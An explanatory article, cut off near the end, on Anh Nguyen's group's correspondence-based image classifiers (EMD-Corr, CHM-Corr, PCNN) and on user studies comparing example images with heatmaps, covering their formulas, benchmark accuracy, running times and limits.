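# Anh Nguyen's visual correspondence-based explanations for image classifiers

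## The researchers, their aim and the basic ideas

Visual correspondence-based explanations show people why an image classifier, a program that names what a picture contains, chose a particular name. The classifier divides a new picture into small squares called patches, pairs some of them with matching patches in labelled training pictures, and takes its answer from the pictures that match best. The user then sees those pairs. For example, someone who submits a photograph of a sparrow gets a species name and up to five photographs of that species, with boxes marking which part of each photograph the classifier matched to which part of the sparrow.

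Giang Nguyen, Mohammad Reza Taesiri and Anh Nguyen developed the method at Auburn University in Alabama and presented it in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They wanted classifiers that would label unusual pictures more accurately, and explanations that would help people tell a right label from a wrong one. They built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Both first find the training pictures that most resemble the input overall, then re-rank them by their five best patch correspondences, each of which pairs a small square of the input with the matching square of a training picture. The two classifiers use different methods to find these pairs.

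### Who did what

Anh Nguyen, who also publishes as Anh Totti Nguyen, is an associate professor of computer science at Auburn University. Giang Nguyen earned his doctorate there under Anh Nguyen in 2025 and is now a research scientist at Guide Labs, a San Francisco company that builds interpretable AI. Taesiri joined the University of Alberta after the 2022 work.

Giang Nguyen led the development of EMD-Corr and the main experiments with people. Taesiri led CHM-Corr, the pilot studies and the data analysis for the main experiments. Anh Nguyen advised the project. The idea of using correspondences as an explanation came from the AI researcher Ken Stanley, whom all three thank for it in their acknowledgements.

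*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* appears as Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) as a preprint and as Taesiri, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) in the conference proceedings. Giang Nguyen and Taesiri contributed equally, and the order of their names is random.

The paper belongs to a series. A year earlier, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) had compared heatmaps with plain example pictures as aids to human judgement. Giang Nguyen did that work with Daeyoung Kim at KAIST, a South Korean university. His slides, *About my research*, describe the earlier papers and two follow-ups from 2024. One let users choose which parts of the picture the classifier should compare. The other introduced PCNN, or probable-class nearest neighbours, which shows one example from each of the AI's most likely classes instead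 of several from its top class.

The 2021 and 2022 experiments addressed different questions. Only the 2021 study compared heatmaps with examples, and its examples were whole pictures without marked patches. The 2022 study tested marked patches but did not show heatmaps to any group of users.

### From a picture to a label

Both 2022 classifiers are built on ResNet-50, a widely used neural network. It passes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through many layers, each of which computes new patterns from the previous layer's output. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger shapes and textures. The last of these layers produces a 7 by 7 grid, with 2,048 numbers for each of 49 regions of the photograph. Averaging over the 49 regions gives a single list of 2,048 numbers, the picture's features. The features come from training rather than from a programmer's design. An algorithm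 adjusted the network on more than a million labelled photographs until it got most of the labels right.

A final layer turns the features into one score per category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If category *c* has the score *z_c*, its probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all categories. With three categories and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 84%, 11% and 4%. The category with the highest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the confidence score. A high score is no guarantee. Softmax always divides the full 100% among the categories the network has, even when the picture belongs to none of them.

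The group's main test collections are ImageNet and CUB. ImageNet holds about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, roughly half of them man-made things, so most people recognise much of its contents. CUB holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and few people without training can name many of them. A classifier usually does well on new pictures of the same kind as its training pictures. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are pictures of another kind, such as pencil sketches of ImageNet objects or photographs altered to cause a mistake.

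### Heatmaps, neighbours and when the explanation is made

An attribution map, or heatmap, is laid over the input picture to highlight the pixels said to matter for the classifier's label. GradCAM, one of the most common of the many methods for making these maps, measures how strongly the chosen category's score would change with each feature in the last grid, and highlights the regions where the influential features are active. Extremal Perturbation searches for a small area of the picture that, kept on its own, gives that category the highest possible score. Both methods show only the input picture and some shading.

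Example-based explanations add other pictures. These can be found by measuring the distance between images' features, which are lists of 2,048 numbers. In their 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists and is near zero when they point in nearly the same direction. The training images at the smallest distance from the input are its nearest neighbours. A *k*-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier does not use the network's final layer and instead gives the input the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues set *k* to 20. If 12 of the 20 neighbours are bee eaters, the label is "bee eater" and the confidence score is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

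A system can find neighbours after it has chosen a label, or use them to choose it. In 2021 an ordinary network chose the label first, and a separate search then fetched the three closest training images from that class. This kind of explanation, produced after the decision, is called post-hoc. The search would have returned three lorikeets for any image labelled "lorikeet", however poor the resemblance, and the network used none of them to choose the label. In a kNN classifier the neighbours' labels determine the answer, so showing some of those neighbours to the user is a built-in explanation, made of evidence the classifier used to decide. The explanations from EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr are also built-in, and the patch pairs are part of the evidence.

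### The task given to people

The researchers mostly used an accept/reject task to test whether explanations are useful. The user sees a picture, the AI's label, its confidence score and, depending on the user's experimental group, some kind of explanation, then says whether the label is right. Nguyen and colleagues chose this design in 2021 because it measures both how well people categorise pictures, reduced to a yes or no, and how well they spot a model's errors.

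The researchers criticized earlier work for mostly scoring heatmaps automatically. One popular measure, the pointing game, counts a heatmap as correct if its brightest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Heatmaps can pass this test every time without helping users catch wrong labels.

People can make a mistake on the task by rejecting a correct label or accepting an incorrect one. Accepting an incorrect label is over-reliance, and how an explanation is designed can make it worse, since anything that looks like supporting evidence may persuade people to agree. A method that makes people accept more labels, whether right or wrong, will look excellent on the pictures the AI gets right.

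The group changed what it meant by "human-AI team accuracy". In 2021 it was the accuracy of people who judged the AI's labels with the AI's help. In the 2022 study, the AI decides the images it is confident about, people judge its labels on the rest, and team accuracy is their combined accuracy. If the team does better than both the people alone and the AI alone, researchers call this complementary performance.

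### The case for examples

Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight only the main object, whether or not the AI is correct. In an example from the 2021 paper, the network labels a photograph of a bee eater "lorikeet". A heatmap for "lorikeet" highlights the bird, but a heatmap for the correct label would probably highlight it too, so the user learns only where the bird is, which was already clear.

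When a classifier labels a bee eater as a lorikeet, showing three real lorikeets beside the photograph lets the user check the label. The bee eater lacks the lorikeets' distinct blue and orange pattern, so examples retrieved to support the label become evidence against it. Examples can also confirm a label that looks doubtful. When foliage or another obstacle hides part of an African hunting dog, close-up photographs of other African hunting dogs help the user recognise the visible part. The researchers arrived at this account by looking through individual pictures after they had their results, so it is best read as a hypothesis about why examples help. Examples also help only if the user can see the difference, and most people cannot tell two nearly identical dog breeds apart.

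Whole pictures also leave the user to guess which part of the example the classifier found similar, a weakness the 2022 paper set out to fix. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with an ibex, a wild goat, photographed against a cloudy blue sky. A kNN classifier labelled it "parachute" because pictures of parachutes also have a lot of cloudy blue sky. Patch correspondences mark what the classifier compared, such as sky with sky or horn with horn. In his slides, Giang Nguyen adds that people also compare two objects feature by feature. He presents correspondences as combining the strengths of both older formats, since they bring in information from outside the input, as neighbours do, and show where the AI's attention lies, as heatmaps are meant to.

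An explanation made after a decision may be plausible yet have little connection to how the network reached its answer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such post-hoc explanations can be "highly unfaithful", and describe their own classifiers as ones that first explain and then predict. If the label comes from the matched patches, those patches are part of how the classifier reached its decision, though how much of the decision they explain depends on the algorithms and on features that remain opaque. The researchers also see a practical benefit. Because the classifiers use a collection of pictures instead of a fixed set of learned prototypes, a developer who finds a bad match can change the collection or replace it.

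Either of these arguments could hold without the other. The 2021 neighbours were post-hoc, so if they helped users, they did so without being faithful to the network's reasoning. A perfectly faithful explanation could still be useless or misleading to a layperson.

### What the explanations are for

Anh Nguyen described the wider plan in March 2022, when the US National Science Foundation awarded him $460,736 for a five-year project on using external knowledge to improve computer vision. McAdory (2022) reported in *AI research leads CSSE assistant professor to NSF CAREER Award* that he wanted AI to think slowly and deliberately, "searching for supporting facts from a knowledge base" when it meets a case unlike any it has seen. A classifier that looks through old pictures before it labels a new one does this fairly literally. Nguyen also wanted users to understand how a system reached its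 conclusion, so that they could debug it and work with it.

In the abstract of a talk at the University of Central Florida, Anh Nguyen (2023) set out the programme as three questions: how to build AIs that are accurate in new edge cases, how to build AIs that maximise the accuracy of the human-AI team, and how to build AIs whose decision-making people can understand and debug. The 2022 paper had addressed all three together. Whether one design can serve them all is an open question, since what makes a classifier more accurate may not make its users more accurate. The talk abstract also proposes "Bottleneck XAI" (XAI means explainable AI), an architecture that would let users learn from an AI, audit it and edit it.

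Giang Nguyen's doctoral thesis, *Transforming the black-box decision-making of AI models into explain-then-answer processes* (2025), names the idea and gives it a much larger purpose. Nguyen proposes to rebuild AI systems so that they produce a traceable rationale before every answer. He argues that this need not reduce performance, and he applies it to language models as well as image classifiers. His abstract opens with climate change and nuclear weapons and ranks AI as perhaps the foremost threat to civilisation. He writes that explain-then-answer systems might give people a fighting chance of working with superhuman AI instead of succumbing to it. Experiments like the accept/reject task can support the narrower claim that people catch more unintentional mistakes, but they have little bearing on this larger one because they don't involve a system that is trying to deceive its user.

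The group later applied the approach to text. Giang Nguyen's joint paper *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (2024) describes a system that breaks a question about a table into small steps and runs each one as a database command, so users can read the actual steps that produced the answer. Tin Nguyen, another of Anh Nguyen's doctoral students, worked with Taesiri, Anh Nguyen and others on *HoT* (2025), in which a language model tags the key facts in a question and refers back to them in its answer.

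Anh Nguyen and Giang Nguyen also co-wrote *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that researchers often design explanations around what they can produce and give too little thought to what users need. In its view, a good explanation lets people verify the reasoning, so that they can detect errors and avoid over-reliance. Its experiment resembles the accept/reject task. Participants read a language model's solution to a school mathematics problem, say whether it is correct and, if it is not, point to the step where it goes wrong.

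## How the two classifiers work and how they score on image benchmarks

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr begin and end in the same way as the kNN classifier. The program first computes the cosine distance between the new picture *Q* and every training picture *G*:

D(Q, G) = 1 − ⟨f(Q), f(G)⟩ / (‖f(Q)‖ ‖f(G)‖).

Here f(Q) and f(G) are the two pictures' lists of 2,048 features, ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. kNN takes a vote among the 20 closest pictures. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr first re-rank the 50 closest by comparing patches, then take the vote among the new top 20. Nguyen and colleagues chose 20 and 50 because these gave the best accuracy of the values they tried.

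Re-ranking cannot select a category if none of its pictures are in the shortlist. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), a study of telling near-identical statues apart, reports this limit for a similar two-stage system. The first stage left the right statue out of its top ten for 107 of 1,157 photographs, so even perfect re-ranking could not have exceeded 90.75% accuracy.

### How the classifiers pair patches

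The patches are the 49 cells of ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid, so two pictures have 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairs of patches.

EMD-Corr takes its name from the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. Each patch gets a share of its picture's total weight, and a patch that resembles the other picture as a whole gets a larger share. A transport plan *F* then specifies how much weight, f_ij, moves from patch *i* of the input to patch *j* of the training picture. The program searches for the plan with the lowest cost,

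Cost(Q, G, F) = Σ_i Σ_j d_ij f_ij, where f_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_i Σ_j f_ij = 1,

and d_ij is the cosine distance between the two patches. The plan must also respect the weight of each patch, so one good match cannot absorb everything. A standard method called the Sinkhorn algorithm approximates the best plan in 100 rounds. EMD-Corr then takes the set *L* of the five pairs that carry the most weight, and ranks the training pictures by

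d_EMD = Σ_(i,j)∈L d_ij f_ij.

Read literally, this formula does not divide by the total weight of the five pairs, so if two pictures match equally well, the one whose plan spreads its weight more thinly over many pairs gets the smaller distance.

CHM-Corr pairs the patches first, then measures their similarity. It pairs them using a separate neural network, Convolutional Hough Matching (CHM), built to find matching points in two photographs. CHM compares features at all positions in the two pictures and strengthens candidate matches that imply a similar shift and change of scale. For the centre of each input patch, it returns a point in the training picture. CHM-Corr discards input patches that have little similarity to the training picture as a whole, computes the cosine similarity of each remaining pair from ResNet-50's features, and adds up the five highest values.

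The two-stage design came from face identification. In *DeepFace-EMD*, Phan and Nguyen (2021) shortlisted the 100 faces most similar to a query and re-ranked them by a mixture of patch-level EMD (70%) and whole-image distance (30%). When the query was a random crop of a face, re-ranking increased how often the right person came first from 87% to about 96%. On uncropped faces, the first stage was already right 98.5% of the time, and re-ranking changed almost nothing. Using EMD on the entire gallery took about 12 times as long and was less accurate.

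EMD-Corr drops the whole-image part of that mixture and sums only five patch pairs, so that a reader can see how each patch contributes to an image's rank. In early trials, nine or more pairs made the display too dense, and three gave users too little information. Limiting the sum to five pairs had little effect on accuracy. EMD-Corr scored 74.93% on ImageNet and 84.98% on CUB with five pairs, against 74.59% and 85.42% with all 2,401. The weights mattered much more for birds, where giving every patch equal weight cut accuracy to 79.72%.

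### The ibex example with numbers

The following example uses invented numbers for the ibex that kNN labelled "parachute". Suppose the 50 closest training pictures include 16 ibexes and 14 parachutes, and the closest 20 contain 9 parachutes, 7 ibexes and 4 pictures of other things. kNN answers "parachute" with 45% confidence because 9 of the 20 closest pictures are parachutes.

CHM-Corr compares the input with each of the 50 pictures. For one ibex picture, the five best pairs match horns, head and legs, with similarities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.80, a total of 4.25. For one parachute picture, the best pairs match sky with sky, at 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70, a total of 3.75, so the ibex picture ranks higher. EMD-Corr would rank them in the same order if it found the same pairs and gave each 4% of the weight. It uses distances, which are one minus the similarities, so the ibex picture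 would score 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03 and the parachute picture 0.04 × 1.25 = 0.05, and the lower score ranks higher. If the new top 20 contains 12 ibexes, the label becomes "ibex" with 60% confidence.

Neither formula gives more weight to animals than to sky, so the parachute picture would have stayed ahead if the sky patches had matched at 0.95. In the real case, both classifiers got the label right, and most of CHM-Corr's pairs were on the animal.

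### Accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 features for all four classifiers, which makes the comparison fairly well controlled. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artworks, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains about 51,000 black-and-white sketches. DAmageNet contains 50,000 ImageNet photographs with pixels changed across the picture to fool classifiers, and Adversarial Patch contains 50,000 with a small disc added for the same purpose.

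| Test set (accuracy, %) | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| DAmageNet | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |
| CUB | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |

The new classifiers do slightly worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and better on all four out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. Much of the OOD improvement comes from replacing ResNet-50's final layer with a vote among neighbours, rather than from re-ranking those neighbours by comparing patches. On Adversarial Patch, the vote raised accuracy by 4.26 points, and re-ranking added only 0.13 (EMD-Corr) or 0.56 (CHM-Corr). On DAmageNet, the vote added 1.66 points and re-ranking less than 0.6. The two steps contributed about equally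 on sketches. ImageNet-R was the only set where almost all of the gain, about 1.5 points, came from re-ranking.

The CUB bird results depend on which images the feature extractor was trained on. The figures in the table come from a ResNet-50 first trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. With features from ImageNet instead, kNN scored 54.72% and EMD-Corr 60.29%, the largest gain from re-ranking in the paper. Nguyen and colleagues see this gain as part of a general pattern in which comparing patches helps on unfamiliar images. CHM-Corr is an exception, scoring 53.65% with the same features, below kNN.

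Nguyen and colleagues report more mixed results in their appendix, from smaller tests on 5,000 images per set. On ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs of objects, ResNet-50 scored 36.54%, kNN 34.80%, EMD-Corr 36.56% and CHM-Corr 35.60%. EMD-Corr beat ResNet-50 by one picture. On ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs, ResNet-50 got nothing right and EMD-Corr got 25 pictures right, or 0.5%. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to ImageNet photographs. In two tests from it, all four classifiers scored within about 0.1 points of one another on mild noise, and ResNet-50 led by 0.44 points on mild blur. The description "consistently" better on OOD images is therefore fair for the four main test sets but not for every test the researchers ran.

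Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people could choose better patches than the algorithm. CUB marks the positions of body parts in each photograph, so they built a version of CHM-Corr that always compares five parts ornithologists use to identify birds, such as the beak, tail and right wing. It scored about 81.5%, compared with 83.27% for the version that chooses patches automatically. Using 10 or 15 parts raised the score only to about 82.3%. One reason is that a fixed list can miss the feature needed to identify a bird. The fixed-part version mistook a white-necked raven for a common raven because none of its five patches covered the white neck feathers. In another case, the automatic version misidentified a pelagic cormorant after leaving out its face, while the fixed-part version identified it correctly.

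Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the automatic patches are more important than the expert ones. That may be true for this algorithm, but CHM-Corr can choose different patches for each training picture and can use the background, while the experts' fixed list loses a patch whenever a body part isn't visible. Plain kNN, which doesn't choose patches, scored higher than both.

### How robust the classifiers are

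The toaster attack tested ResNet-50's weaknesses more than the new classifiers' strengths. An algorithm adjusted a disc covering 5% of the picture to make ResNet-50 answer "toaster" with 90% confidence. The attack targeted the output of ResNet-50's final layer, which kNN, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr don't use. This is probably why replacing that layer with kNN produced most of the gain. An attacker who knew about EMD-Corr could instead design a disc whose features match patches in real toaster photographs, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test such an attack. On DAmageNet, both classifiers are still wrong about 92% of the time despite the improvement.

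Better features have since brought far larger gains on the natural OOD sets. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network trained on images without labels. With its features frozen and only a simple final layer trained on ImageNet, it scored 91.1% on ImageNet-R, 71.3% on sketches, 86.9% on ImageNet-A and 79.0% on ObjectNet. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*, report 96.2% on ImageNet-R, 93.2% on ImageNet-A and 87.0% on ObjectNet for a model that picks the category name that best fits the picture, without training on ImageNet's labels. EMD-Corr scored 37.75% on ImageNet-R, but the gap is weak evidence about patch matching itself because the training data differ so much. ResNet-50 learned from 1.3 million photographs, and Zhang and colleagues' model from 3.5 billion pairs of images and text, which probably include many cartoons and drawings. ImageNet-R may hardly count as out-of-distribution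 for such a model.

A classifier that scores well on these sets may still be unstable when images are edited in ordinary ways. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models' features were generally not robust to these edits, which also reduced accuracy on tasks that used the features. A nearest-neighbour classifier built on them would have the same problem, because a change in the features can alter which pictures count as neighbours.

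Nearest neighbours remain useful with stronger features. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024), a kNN classifier using DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, reached 83.5% on ImageNet, below the 86.3% of a trained final layer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles images and text, scored 69.6% from the picture alone and 88.5% when it was also given the 50 nearest neighbours and their labels. This method uses the same two-stage idea as the correspondence-based classifiers, with a shortlist of the same size, but Gemini supplies no patch scores for a user to check.

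### Running time

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr are slow. Nguyen and colleagues timed them on 1,000 ImageNet images, using one GPU for everything except the kNN search, which ran on a CPU with software built for fast searching.

| Method or step | Seconds per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 |
| kNN | 17 |
| EMD-Corr re-ranking | 2,219 |
| CHM-Corr re-ranking | 10,643 |

EMD-Corr spends about 2.2 seconds re-ranking for each picture and CHM-Corr more than 10, and they score at most 1.6 points higher than kNN on the four OOD sets. Storing the features of the ImageNet training pictures also takes 9.8 GB of disk space. Re-ranking only the doubtful cases would save time. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, re-ranking the 10% of photographs with the smallest first-stage lead raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.3% with the best of three matching methods, although the margins of error overlap widely. The same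 rule would cut EMD-Corr's re-ranking time to around 220 seconds.

### How much the matches explain

The explanations from EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr can reasonably be called faithful at the re-ranking stage, because only the five marked pairs count toward a picture's score, and the scores determine which pictures vote.

The claim is weaker for the rest of the process. Whole-image features select the shortlist, and no patch pairs explain that selection. Even within a pair, the user sees that two squares matched but not which of their 2,048 numbers made them similar. The numbers for a square also reflect its surroundings, because each layer of ResNet-50 combines information from neighbouring regions. A match between two horns may therefore depend partly on the sky behind them. In EMD-Corr, the weight of each pair depends on a plan for all 49 patches in each picture. In CHM-Corr, another neural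 network selects the pairs, and its choices are just as hard to interpret.

The user also sees only part of the vote, because the display contains at most five pictures, all from the winning category. If one sparrow species wins by 11 votes to 9, no picture of the runner-up appears. In one case, CHM-Corr correctly labelled a trilobite that kNN had called a chain-link fence, but only two of its 20 voting pictures were trilobites. The explanation showed those two pictures and a confidence score of 10%, which indicated weak support, but not the 18 pictures with other labels.

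### Re-ranking the likely labels with PCNN

The follow-up that introduced PCNN, posted in 2023 and published in 2024, re-ranks labels instead of training pictures. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, start with an existing classifier, C, and leave it unchanged. They take its ten most probable categories and find the training picture in each that is nearest to the input. A second network, the comparator S, looks at the input and one of these pictures and gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether they show the same category. The new score for category *c* is

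score(c) = C_c(x) × S(x, n_c),

where *x* is the input, C_c(x) is the original probability and n_c is the nearest picture from that category. Suppose C gives Caspian tern 60% and elegant tern 30%, and S scores the two comparisons 0.2 and 0.9 (again, invented numbers). The products are 0.12 and 0.27, so the label changes to elegant tern.

The researchers trained S on pairs of pictures. For each training picture, they used the nearest pictures of the same category as positive examples and the nearest pictures from wrong categories to which C gave high probabilities as negatives. These hard negatives train S to detect small differences between similar species. Final accuracy on CUB was 88.59% with them and 86.55% with negatives from random categories.

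That 88.59% compares with 85.83% for the original ResNet-50 and 84.98% for EMD-Corr. Gains were smaller for car models (89.73% to 91.06%) and dog breeds (85.82% to 86.31%). Re-ranking dog breeds by S alone, rather than by the product of the two scores, reduced accuracy to 83.39%. C's ten most probable categories include the right bird 98.63% of the time, so re-ranking has plenty of room to improve accuracy. The combined system takes about 65 seconds per 1,000 pictures, roughly seven times as long as ResNet-50 but far less than EMD-Corr. The researchers used test-set accuracy to choose how many categories to draw training pairs from, which may have slightly inflated the results.

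In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the trained comparator with cosine similarity between ResNet-50 features. Re-ranking by that similarity alone gave 60.20% accuracy on CUB, and patch-level EMD gave 54.83%, compared with 87.72% for the trained comparator. These tests used one picture per category, while the 2022 method, EMD-Corr, uses a vote among 20, which probably explains much of its higher accuracy. A close match with any single picture is therefore weak evidence of a bird's species, even though EMD-Corr shows its users single pictures.

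PCNN improves accuracy partly by giving up some of the earlier method's transparency. A user can see the ten original probabilities, the ten comparison scores and how their products changed the order. According to the paper, this does not explain how C computed its probabilities. S is also a trained neural network, and its score comes without marked patches, so a user can see that S classed two terns as the same species but not which features led to that result.

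## Experiments comparing example images with heatmaps

A classifier's benchmark score does not show whether its explanations help people. Nguyen's group tested this in 2021 for heatmaps and plain nearest neighbours. The group's claim that examples help more than heatmaps rests on that study, because participants in the 2022 study did not see heatmaps.

### How the 2021 study worked

The AI was ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet-50. It labels 73.31% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay users online and kept the 320 who passed the attention checks. Of these, 161 judged ImageNet pictures and 159 judged pictures from Stanford Dogs, a dataset covering 120 breeds. Everyone saw the AI's label and confidence score while doing the accept/reject task.

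One group saw nothing more. Two groups also saw a heatmap of the AI's decision, made with GradCAM for one group and Extremal Perturbation for the other. A fourth group saw an object map, which looks like a heatmap but comes from a separate network that finds the main object in any picture without using ResNet-34. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were closest to the input.

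Before each question, every user also read a short definition of the AI's label and saw three random training pictures of it, so the heatmap groups had examples too. The neighbour group saw three more pictures that closely resembled the input. The study may therefore understate how much examples help someone who would otherwise have none.

For each collection, the researchers used 150 photographs that the AI labelled correctly, 150 that it got wrong and 150 adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to make it fail. They balanced the unaltered photographs by difficulty. On "easy" photographs, the AI was either right with at least 80% confidence or wrong with less than 30%. On "hard" ones, it was either right with less than 30% confidence or wrong with at least 80%. On "medium" ones, its confidence was between 40% and 60%.

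| What users saw | ImageNet: mean user accuracy (%) | Stanford Dogs: mean user accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| GradCAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, users shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than users shown GradCAM or the object map. They also scored 2.23 points higher than users shown Extremal Perturbation, but the researchers do not list this difference as significant. GradCAM users scored about the same as people who saw only a confidence score, or a map with no information about the classifier. This suggests that GradCAM was of little use to them for this task.

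The order changed on dog images, where people shown nearest neighbours and people shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps both did significantly worse than people shown only a confidence score. No group did well, though. The AI was wrong on two thirds of the images, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%.

### Why neighbours look both harmful and helpful on dogs

Most of the neighbour group's deficit on dogs came from the adversarial images. The group trailed the confidence-only group by only 1.6 points on the unaltered photographs. In one adversarial case, the AI labelled a Bernese mountain dog a Gordon setter. The two breeds look alike, so pictures of real Gordon setters made the wrong label more believable.

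The appendix by Nguyen and colleagues breaks down the results for unaltered photographs:

| Unaltered dog photographs: users' accuracy (%) | Confidence only | GradCAM | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right with high confidence | 86.67 | 90.29 | 97.46 |
| AI wrong, at any confidence | 41.71 | 39.47 | 33.01 |
| Balanced mix, AI right on half | 58.33 | 58.47 | 56.73 |

Seeing nearest-neighbour images made people more willing to agree with the AI. People who saw them accepted 73.40% of its labels in the balanced mix, compared with 66.67% in the confidence-only group. Agreeing more often lowers users' accuracy in an experiment where the AI is often wrong, but raises it where the AI is usually right.

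To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, the researchers weighted each kind of photograph by how often it occurs. Photographs that the AI labels correctly with high confidence made up a sixth of the unaltered photographs in the experiment but carry 70.93% of the weight. These photographs alone put users shown neighbours 7.7 points ahead of users shown confidence scores. Users shown neighbours had a weighted accuracy of 82.88%, the best result on dogs. The AI alone scored 81.14%, using a rule that accepts any label with at least 50% confidence, and every other group of users scored below that.

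The narrow win over the AI is doubtful because the two figures cover different photographs. The users' estimate leaves out photographs on which the AI's confidence was between 30% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, about a fifth of the dog pictures, while the AI's figure includes them. Of the remaining photographs, 74.13% are easy and 20.19% are medium. By definition, the 50% rule gets every easy one right and every hard one wrong. If it is right on half of the medium ones, the AI alone scores about 84%, which is better than the people shown neighbours. The comparison between neighbours and heatmaps is unaffected, since all the users' figures leave out the same photographs.

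Weighting also changes the ImageNet result. The AI alone scored 80.79%, users shown confidence scores 84.79% and the best heatmap group 88.77%. Users shown neighbours also scored about four points higher than those shown confidence scores, which put them roughly level with the best heatmap group on ordinary photographs of everyday things. The clear lead for neighbours on ImageNet appears in the harder, artificial mix that included adversarial images.

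### Experts and automatic scores

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who used neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.00%. Lay users had also done better with neighbours, but this sample was so small that one or two weak performers could account for much of the gap. The researchers also picked each group for its familiarity with the method it would use, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

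They then checked whether standard automatic scores for heatmaps, namely the pointing game and two measures of overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object, predict how well people do with them. The highest correlation with user accuracy was 0.22, for GradCAM on ImageNet, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. For GradCAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, the correlations lay between −0.12 and 0.07. Developers can therefore learn very little about a heatmap method's value to users from its pointing score. The test covered only photographs that the AI had labelled correctly, so it is still unknown whether these scores predict how well heatmaps help people spot the AI's errors.

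### Tests by other researchers

In the closest independent comparison, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024), Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues gave 501 people a mushroom-picking task and assigned them to different explanations of an AI's classifications. They compared GradCAM, nearest neighbours and a method that names visual concepts detected inside the network. Neighbours improved people's decisions the most overall, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another, so a different selection might have produced a different ranking. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. This result, from a different team, task and set of pictures, fits the 2021 explanation of the bee eater and the lorikeets.

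Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) got a less favourable result for a related kind of example in *HIVE*, which presents a framework for testing explanations on people. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Two of the methods they tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare the input with prototypes, small patches of training pictures that the model has learned to use as reference points. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about nearest neighbours.

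In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible bird species, without the species' names, and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would score 25%. When the AI's answer was right, participants scored 71.2% with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the AI was wrong, GradCAM users scored 26.4%, no better than guessing. The researchers did not test the prototype methods on cases where the AI was wrong.

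In a second task, which was closer to accept/reject, participants saw one prediction and one explanation at a time. They believed similar shares of the correct predictions with GradCAM (72.4%) and ProtoPNet (73.2%), but they believed 67.2% of the wrong ones with GradCAM and 53.6% with ProtoPNet. So ProtoPNet did better in this task, whereas GradCAM had done better when people compared four explanations side by side. Individual scores varied widely in both tasks, and the researchers had simplified the prototype displays considerably to make them usable. Still, the results show that which explanation works better can depend on the task.

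Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. This is a problem for any explanation that relies on resemblance, because a user who can't see why two patches match can't judge whether the match is good. Like the 2021 study, HIVE found almost no relation between automatic heatmap scores and people's responses.

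### Do people notice when the examples are unsuitable?

A classifier can choose examples for a bad reason, as when kNN matched an ibex to parachutes because of the sky. Ideally, users would notice that the examples share a background and trust the classifier less. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each explanation consisted of five other images, and participants were told that these activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared a feature with the original image, such as the person's distance from the tracks, that implied the AI had used it.

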